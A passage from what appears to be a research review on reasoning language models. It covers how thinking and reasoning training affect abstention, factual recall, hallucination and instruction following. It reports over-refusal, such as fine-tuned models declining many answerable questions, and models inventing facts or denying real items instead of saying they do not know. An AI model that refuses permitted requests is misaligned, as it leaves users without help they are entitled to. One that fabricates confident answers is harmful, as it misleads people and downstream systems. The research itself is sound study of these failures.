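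Their best-known figure, an average drop of 24% in abstention, comes from two other models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B. Both learned from written thinking traces and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so neither was directly trained with a zero threshold. They may have learned to abstain less from their training examples, because if a teacher model always answers, its traces will nearly always end in an answer.

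The two models did worse even on maths and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest, and often invented the missing information. Their thinking traces expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. These findings suggest that the models often have the information they need to abstain, and that training has made them less likely to act on it.

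### Abstention with thinking on and off

Turning thinking on also tends to reduce abstention, though less consistently. The best-controlled test is *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 of them are in a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. The other 300 are about things covered only in wiki pages created later, so the correct response from a model trained before then is that it lacks the information. The correct abstention rate is the share of those 300 questions on which the model gives that response.

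Thirteen of the models could run with thinking on or off using the same weights. When they had to answer from memory, thinking significantly lowered the correct abstention rate in eight of them, by an average of 14 percentage points, and significantly raised it in none. When the models also received five passages from the old wiki, the effect varied by model.

Thinking mostly replaced the lost abstentions with what Thakur and colleagues call premise denials, which are unfounded claims that something doesn't exist. It replaced them much less often with invented facts about the thing. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the armour was too new to be in the old wiki. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B's answer was that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. A player who had just picked up the armour would notice the mistake,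 but an automated system using the answer might not. When Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions, their finding about thinking no longer held in the same form.

Access to the wiki passages had a far larger effect than thinking. Across all models and settings, it raised the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting models request up to two more rounds of passages lowered the rate to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a point.

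Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, ran a similar comparison on medical multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. Thinking made Qwen models choose that option slightly less often on both question sets. In *AbstentionBench*, s1.1 became more accurate as its thinking limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, but its abstention got worse on UMWP and did not improve on another set of altered maths problems. Tests of o1 at different effort settings gave mixed results.

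In one experiment, however, a model abstained more often when it reasoned more. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Any information a model gives about one of these is a hallucination, so their hallucination rate is the share of all responses that don't abstain. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question. When asked where an invented term came from, it answered 73% of the time at low effort and 44% at medium. The comparison leaves out responses that ran past the length limit, which became common at medium effort, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

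Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but their evidence for this is weak. They compare GPT-OSS 20B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with unrelated models. Averaged over four types of question about invented terms, Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rate, at 69%, compared with 45% for the R1-Distill model. Qwen3 8B, which comes from a family with reasoning training, had one of the lowest rates, at 5%.

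Their results do show that the wording of a question matters a lot. GPT-OSS 20B at low effort wrongly accepted an invented term only 4% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, but 73% of the time when the question took its existence for granted. A model can therefore reject a made-up term when asked about it, yet still supply details when the question assumes the term is real.

### Rewarding abstention

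A developer can score an abstention above a wrong answer by subtracting points for errors or giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being right is above a. Half a point for abstaining sets this threshold at 1/2, as does a one-point penalty for errors with no credit for abstaining. GRPO treats these two rewards identically because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation.

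Penalizing wrong answers is likely to make the model stop trying hard problems before it has learned to solve them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved fewer than one in six AIME problems when its training began. If the penalty were set so that answering was worthwhile only with a better than 50% chance of being right, a model at that level would get more reward by declining a typical AIME problem than by attempting it. If it began declining every time, it would stop learning from those problems. A developer could avoid this by introducing the penalty late in training or using it only on factual questions.

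Shi and colleagues instead rewarded refusal only where it was correct. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Refusing an answerable problem still earned 0. The table gives percentages after ordinary training, then after training with the unanswerable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
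|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Refused: SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Refused: altered competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Correct: GSM8K (school maths) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| Correct: MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Correct: AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

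Three of the four models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable questions. The smallest learned little at this proportion and needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems. A mix with 1% had almost no effect on any model. Accuracy fell slightly on the easier tests and by 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

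The high refusal rates on SelfAware can't establish that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, though Shi and colleagues take them as a sign of this. Every SelfAware question they used was unanswerable, and every answerable test was in maths, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except well-posed maths problems would have scored just as well.

Thakur and colleagues checked for over-refusal in three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, many of which had answers in the wiki passages it was given. All three models had about the same balance between caution and helpfulness as the most cautious ordinary models. The fine-tuning made them decline more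 questions, but there was little sign that it made them better at telling which ones to decline.

### Checking the reasoning step by step

Li and Ng propose a remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), that targets false statements in the reasoning itself. It requires a passage of evidence for each factual question. A separate model compares every sentence of the reasoning with the passage and scores it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for the final answer.

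FSPO also adjusts the advantage of individual sentences, which would otherwise all share the response's advantage. It reverses the sign for sentences in a successful answer that the passage contradicts, and for sentences in an unsuccessful answer that the passage supports. If a successful response had an advantage of +2.65, a sentence that the passage contradicts would get −2.65.

Li and Ng trained three models this way on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions. For the model that started from Qwen2.5-7B, truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, correct choices on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Any reinforcement learning on the same questions would have produced some of these gains, but FSPO also did better than ordinary GRPO on the same data on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, the two benchmarks on which Li and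 Ng compared them.

The method needs a reliable passage for every factual question, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell when Li and Ng increased the number of factual questions to 8,000. It also does little to encourage abstaining. Suppose the reasoning has N sentences, only one of which states the answer, and the passage is irrelevant to the others. A right guess receives a reward of 1 + 1/N, a wrong guess that the passage contradicts receives −1/N, and an abstention receives 0. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the probability of being right, p, is above 1/(N + 2). This threshold is 33% for one sentence but less than 5% for twenty, because the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks as the reasoning gets longer.

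An easier option is to change the model's instructions instead of its weights. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, which the model receives before each question, describing when it should abstain. The prompt increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more unnecessary refusals. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but the result shows that some of the lost abstention is easy to recover.

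Reasoning models can also be inclined to abstain when they are released. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can both reason at length before answering, refused up to 70% of the questions they were uncertain about, according to Techzine (2025). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more, particularly when they couldn't search the web, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Neither article explains which part of Anthropic's training produced the caution. eWeek adds that when Claude did answer despite being uncertain, its accuracy was low.

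## What thinking first does to the recall of a fact

A question such as "Which country administers Christmas Island?" needs little reasoning, but models usually answer slightly more of these questions correctly when they think first. This is a net gain, since thinking corrects some wrong answers but also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Testing the same weights with thinking off and on shows how often each change happens.

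### Rescued and overturned answers

Every question has one of four outcomes. The table sorts 100 questions by outcome, with invented numbers.

| | Wrong with thinking | Right with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without thinking** | 30 | 15 |
| **Right without thinking** | 5 | 50 |

This model gets 55 questions right without thinking and 65 with it. Accuracy rises by 10 points because thinking corrects 15 wrong answers and makes 5 right ones wrong. Correcting 30 and making 20 wrong would produce the same rise, so the two accuracy figures alone don't show how many right answers were lost.

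*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of the four outcomes for five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of correct direct answers that became wrong when the model thought first.

| Model size | Wrong in both modes | Rescued | Overturned | Right in both modes | Right direct answers overturned |
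|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 4B | 48.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 34.0% | 15% |
| 8B | 36.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14% |
| 14B | 30.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 11% |
| 32B | 28.6% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 54.9% | 10% |

Thinking raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points at every model size. The net gain was smaller on NQ_Open, a set of open-domain factual questions, where thinking changed 9.4% of the 8B model's answers from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong. On GSM8K, a school maths test, it changed less than 2% from right to wrong at every size.

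Wang and colleagues call the overturned answers "thinking-induced hallucination", but some may not be hallucinations, because the scoring counts refusals as wrong answers. Chance also accounts for some of them, since the models sample their answers at random and two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions. If a model gets a question right half the time in either mode, it will be right without thinking and wrong with thinking a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often two runs in the same mode disagree.

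Their training data does suggest that part of the effect is real. They asked each TriviaQA training question six times in each mode and kept those on which the modes clearly differed. For the 4B model, these included questions it got right at least five times without thinking and at most once with thinking, a gap that chance would seldom produce.

Traces in which thinking overturned a correct answer often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused". When it answered directly, one model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues infer that the model often has the fact but loses track of it while thinking, which is a different fault from the endless loops and mismatched answers that Yao and colleagues found. The phrases are weak evidence,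 since a model could also write "But wait" just before correcting a mistake, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often it appears in traces where thinking fixed a wrong answer.

### Training both modes together

Wang and colleagues propose MARGO, a version of GRPO, to reduce these losses. It samples eight answers to each question, six with thinking and two without, and calculates the advantages from all eight together. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and any other answer −1, with a bonus of 0.05 for proper formatting.

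Suppose two of the six thinking answers are right, and so are both direct answers. The thinking answers have a mean reward of −0.33, and their average advantage is zero when they are compared only with each other. In the combined group the mean reward is 0, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the thinking answers have an average advantage of −0.33 and the direct answers +1. Combining the groups therefore gives thinking a negative average advantage on questions where it does harm and a positive one where it helps.

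This can't be the whole explanation for MARGO's results. The prompt determines whether the model thinks, so the model can't respond by thinking less often. In the basic form of this training, subtracting the same amount from the score of every thinking answer to a question also leaves the average update unchanged, because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all fall in proportion. The benefit may instead come through the shared weights, if practice at correct direct answers also improves the answers given after thinking. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

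The table gives average accuracy on six sets of factual questions.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Thinking on | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Thinking on, after ordinary GRPO on the same questions | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| After MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

MARGO also reduced the share of overturned answers on all three sets where Wang and colleagues measured it, and maths scores rose slightly. The choice of training questions mattered as much as the method. With randomly chosen questions, the 4B model averaged 22.9%, about the same as with no extra training. Both the reward and the scores count a refusal as a false answer, so some of the improvement may come from more guessing.

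### How thinking can retrieve a fact

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking gives a model access to facts it would almost never produce directly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The other was a sample from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed question templates. Each model answered every question 100 times with thinking and 100 times without.

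Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised it for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, scores with and without thinking should converge as k grows. But more varied guesses would also raise pass@k. Someone who asks once gets only the smaller gain at k = 1. Splitting questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and thinking showed no sign of helping more on questions labelled as more complex.

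Part of the gain comes from computation alone. A model does another round of computation for every token in its trace, whatever the token is. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its real traces it scored about 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text produced most of the improvement in single answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which indicates that length mattered, not just being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then lowered the scores.

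Filler never matched real thinking across repeated attempts, so the content of the traces also matters. Gekhman and colleagues call the second mechanism factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers extracted the facts from the trace, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to Gemini with thinking off. The model answered correctly again, but failed when given filler of similar length.

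Lists of facts also worked better than filler on both question sets. However, the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in a list. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the right name among a few candidates.

Priming can also mislead a model if the facts it recalls are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. The figures on EntityQuestions were 71.1% and 32.2%.

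Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces within each question. They plotted success with false facts against success with true facts, and took a slope below 1 (0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other) as evidence of harm. This evidence is weak because some of the success rates are based on as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates with true facts would flatten the slope even if false facts did no harm.

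Checking the facts in a reasoning trace can still be useful without proof that false ones cause the errors. In the researchers' simulation, choosing only traces with verified facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, though this requires a separate fact-checker.

### Longer thinking

Once a model is thinking, thinking for longer seems to add little to its recall of facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without web access. They lengthened the thinking by raising the effort setting, raising the token budget, or adding "Wait" when a model tried to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, and calculated the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions.

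Accuracy stayed roughly flat for most models as they reasoned more. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. The Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, but mainly because their smallest budgets had cut the reasoning short. Hallucination rates on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS 20B.

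Most of the new errors came from questions the models had previously declined to answer, including 95% of GPT-OSS 20B's new false answers on SimpleQA. Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, hallucinated less with longer thinking, mainly because they declined more questions. On SimpleQA, about nine in ten of the false answers they avoided became abstentions.

Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias. In one trace, GPT-OSS 20B moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while making up supporting details, and 2005 was wrong. As further evidence, they report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. If the traces with wrong answers grew by the same factor, the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as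 many tokens at high effort, so the model didn't settle on it sooner.

These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare shorter with longer thinking and note that turning thinking on can still help. They also count false answers, which pass@k ignores.

### When the fact is stored

Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical limit on what thinking can do. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and nothing else the model knows helps to choose between them. Let I be the information the trained model contains about the right answer. Thinking only processes what is already in the model, so it can't increase I. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

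chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, then I = 0 and m = 365, and the chance of error is at least 88% however long the model thinks. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong more than 99% of the time. When I is large, thinking may help the model use information it has but can't retrieve directly.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Thinking to Recall*, supports this distinction. In models optimised for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts it hadn't stored.

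Extra thinking is more useful when a model can search for facts it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure information. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by over 10 percentage points.

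### When the answer can be inferred

Thinking should also help when a model can work out the answer from information in the question, as on GSM8K. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) complicates this expectation. It describes simulated worlds to a model and tests it with questions about them, counting any false answer as a hallucination. One world is a grid with rooms, doors, fires and floods. Some questions are about what the model has just observed, such as whether an object is present. Others are causal, such as which tiles will still be passable after a flood has spread.

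| Hallucination rate in the grid world | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, observed facts | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, causal questions | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, observed facts | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal questions | 19.7% | 24.0% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting consequences gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states. But the pattern didn't recur in their other worlds. In chess, thinking lowered the causal error rate slightly for both Claude models and from 52% to 13% for GPT-5.4-mini. On questions about software sessions in a Linux terminal, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the maximum setting, with gains in every category. Thinking may cause problems in certain long simulations, but these results don't show that it harms causal reasoning in general.

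### When the question invites invention

If the fact is neither stored nor inferable, the best response is to abstain. Longer thinking can then do harm by producing a plausible answer when the model would otherwise have said "I don't know". GPT-OSS 20B abstained less often with longer thinking in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but more often in Jung and Gonen's questions about made-up terms. This may be because Zhao and colleagues told the model to answer only when sure, so it already abstained often with little thinking, whereas in Jung and Gonen's test it readily supplied origins for nonexistent terms at low effort.

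Thinking had similarly mixed effects when models had to check someone else's text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models real passages, some with altered facts, and encyclopedia-style entries about things that don't exist. The models could label a text as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. On average, thinking made five Qwen3 models better at finding and correcting the errors in the real passages. Related stored facts helped in one case, where a passage had Samsung televisions running webOS and a model caught the mistake by recalling that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen.

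On the invented entries, thinking made the same models identify more fabrications and answer "uncertain" less often. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence. The result doesn't show that the models got better at detecting fabrications, because every entry in this test was fabricated and "uncertain" earned half a point. A model that only became more willing to call entries false would also score higher.

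Someone deciding whether to turn thinking on usually can't tell in advance whether the model has stored the fact. Choosing the better mode for each question would raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 56% with thinking always on to 64%, although some of that gain would be sampling luck. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to make this choice from the question alone. With it, Qwen3-4B averaged 21.5% across the six question sets, compared with 22.8% when it thought every time.

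## Instruction following after reasoning training and under longer thinking

A model can solve a maths problem correctly and still ignore the user's instructions about how to present the answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured how often this happens with MathIF, a benchmark that adds checkable instructions, or constraints, to maths problems. A prompt with two constraints looks like this (the problem is invented, and the constraints are of the kind MathIF uses):

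> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. How many are left? Do not use any commas in your response. Finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?"

Suppose a model replies, "6 trays of 12 make 72 rolls. After selling 50, the baker has 22 left. Any other questions?" The response meets the constraint on its ending but breaks the constraint against commas, because there is one after "50". Hard accuracy is 1 if a response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, so this response scores 0. Soft accuracy is the share of constraints met, here 1/2. MathIF scores the maths separately, and the answer of 22 is correct.

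The benchmark has 420 prompts built from 15 constraints, which cover length, wording, format, and how a response begins or ends. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The problems range from school maths (GSM8K) to AIME. A program checks every constraint, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

Even the best of the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.71% of the prompts. The larger Qwen3-32B did so on 43.81%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, on 15.47%.

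Every model had lower hard accuracy on prompts with two constraints than on prompts with one, and 18 of the 23 did even worse with three. Qwen3-14B, one of the exceptions, met all the constraints on 64% of prompts with one constraint, 41% with two and 48% with three. Soft accuracy often held steady or rose as the number of constraints grew. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help a model follow each one, but the prompts with three may use easier constraints.

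### Training on maths

Fu and colleagues studied how reasoning training affects instruction following by training four small base models on maths and testing them before and after. The supervised stage used 18,000 correct thinking traces from QwQ-32B. The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with a reward for the right answer, and one version added 0.1 for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. None of the rewards depended on following a user's constraints. The table gives hard accuracy in per cent.

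| Starting model | Before | Supervised | Supervised, then RL | RL alone | RL alone, with tag reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its hard accuracy after both training stages, while its average score on five maths tests rose from 13.6% to 32.8%. It lost less after reinforcement learning alone, and hardly any when the reward included the tags.

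Most of the other drops are small. Each prompt counts for 0.24 points, so the fall from 10.00% to 9.52% is two prompts, and only Qwen2.5-7B lost more than nine. A score near 10% on 420 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or six prompts. Fifteen of the 16 trained versions scored below their starting model, but each set of four is compared with the same starting score, so if that score were high by chance, all four would look worse.

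The starting models were also poor at following constraints, so their scores had little room to fall. Most of the trained versions scored between 7% and 9%. A model that ignored the constraints entirely might score about the same, since it would sometimes stay under a word limit or avoid a forbidden word by chance.

Losses are larger when the starting model is good at following instructions. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 78.7% on IFEval, compared with 90.4% for its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. s1-32B and OlympicCoder-32B each scored about 23 points below their starting models. All three learned from written solutions without reasoning reinforcement learning, so these losses come from distillation. In a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues also found a large loss on IFEval from distillation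 but none from reinforcement learning.

The evidence on reinforcement learning alone is much less consistent. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on 7,500 maths problems, and both improved on IFEval on average. The table lists the before-and-after comparisons in which training had no supervised stage and the reward didn't check constraints.

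| Starting model | Experiment | Test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fu and colleagues | MathIF | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fu and colleagues | MathIF | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wei and colleagues | IFEval | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wei and colleagues | IFEval | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wei and colleagues | MathIF | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues | IFEval | +0.8 |
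| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek (R1-Zero) | IFEval | −12.0 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems sometimes harms instruction following, but not consistently. Some of the gains in instruction following may have little to do with reasoning, because a base model that learns to answer a question and stop will also break fewer constraints.

Wei and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each IFEval prompt and measured the share of prompts on which at least one response met every constraint. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this share fell by 9.8 points after maths training, even though the average success rate rose. More prompts had either 32 successes or none, and fewer had mixed results. The trained model is therefore better for someone who asks once, but worse for a developer who wants to train it further on constraints, because GRPO learns only from prompts with mixed results.

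### Longer thinking on the same problems

Fu and colleagues also suspected that long thinking traces cause models to violate constraints, regardless of how the models were trained. They sorted three models' responses into six groups by trace length and found that responses in the groups with longer traces followed fewer constraints.

Harder problems usually take more thinking, so this grouping also sorts the problems by difficulty. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the GSM8K prompts and 18% of the AIME prompts. Longer thinking may be the reason hard problems lead to more violations, or difficulty may cause both the longer thinking and the violations. Some of the longest traces may also have reached the 16,384-token limit, and a response cut off there can't end with a required phrase.

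Forcing a model to think longer about the same problems avoids this confusion. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop thinking, and repeated this two to eight times. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they added more "Waits". This is the most direct evidence that longer thinking does harm, but it comes from one very small model and only the 90 GSM8K prompts. A forced "Wait" may also make a model ramble after it has solved an easy problem, which it might not do when it thinks longer without being forced.

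In another experiment, the researchers gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit taught the model to be brief.

| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
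| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

Soft accuracy falls at every step as the token limit rises. Hard accuracy differs by at most 20 prompts across the versions, and it is slightly higher for the 4,000-token version than for the 2,000-token one. The trend is probably real, but each row comes from a single training run.

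Fu and colleagues' last experiment produced the largest effect. When the model finished thinking, they added "Wait" and repeated the constraints, so that the model read them again just before answering. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its share of correct maths answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The repetition helped R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B less, raising hard accuracy from 17.14% to 21.66% while correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one percentage point of soft accuracy and lost 22 percentage points of correctness.

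Qwen3-32B, at least, still had much of the missing ability and only needed the instruction repeated. Fu and colleagues propose that the distance between the instruction and the answer was the problem, but their experiment can't establish this. Repeating the instruction puts it closer to the answer but also makes it more prominent, and they didn't test whether stating the constraints twice at the start would work as well.

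They also argue that models tend to sacrifice either the maths or the constraints. In four models, fewer responses succeeded at both than at either one alone. But three of those models solved fewer than half of the problems, so most of their responses that met the constraints would have been wrong even if correctness were unrelated to following constraints.

Wei and colleagues published figures that allow a better test. They sampled 16 responses to each of 290 MathIF prompts from Qwen3-8B-Base and from two versions of it trained separately with reinforcement learning. The last column is the share of responses that would be expected to succeed at both if success at one were unrelated to success at the other.

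| Model | Correct | Met every constraint | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| Trained on maths | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Trained on constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

The observed and calculated shares are very close, so these models don't seem to sacrifice one goal for the other within a response. Maths training improved the answers but did not change instruction following. This failure to transfer is a weaker effect than the trade-off between intelligence and obedience that Fu and colleagues describe.

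### Asking models to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether thinking also interferes with following ordinary requests. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three simple constraints each, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions whose constraints may depend on one another. A response that fails a ComplexBench constraint automatically fails every constraint that depends on it. Rules check some ComplexBench constraints, and a language model judges the others.

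Most of the 15 models were ordinary chat models, which Li and colleagues ran once with the plain instruction and once with a prompt to think step by step about the constraints before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they thought first, and on ComplexBench all of them did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval.

Some much larger models also lost several points on IFEval. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 85.6% to 77.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 85.2% to 84.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues also compared V3 with R1, which scored 83.3% on IFEval, and found almost no difference between the two on ComplexBench.

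Li and colleagues read the responses to see what had changed. Thinking helped with some exact requirements. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to end a cover letter with a phone number and nothing after it. It added a full stop when it answered directly, but not when it thought about the constraint first. In other cases, thinking led models to focus on the content and miss a word limit, or to add a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

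Li and colleagues print two examples of harm in full, and both are debatable. In one, the user asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude's haiku had no commas, but it was scored as a violation because its thinking did. In the other, the user banned commas but also asked the model to repeat the entire request, which contained a comma. After thinking, Claude copied the request more completely, including the comma, and was marked wrong. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the losses came from cases like these.

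They then tried four remedies:

- **Worked examples.** They put three or four corrected examples in the prompt. Results varied widely, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- **Self-reflection.** The model checked its draft against the constraints and revised it if necessary. This helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on ComplexBench.
- **Letting the model choose.** The model decided from the instruction whether to think. This helped every model on ComplexBench, although models often chose to think when it did no good.
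- **A trained classifier.** A separate model, trained on half of the prompts, made the choice instead. It improved nearly every score, and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval.

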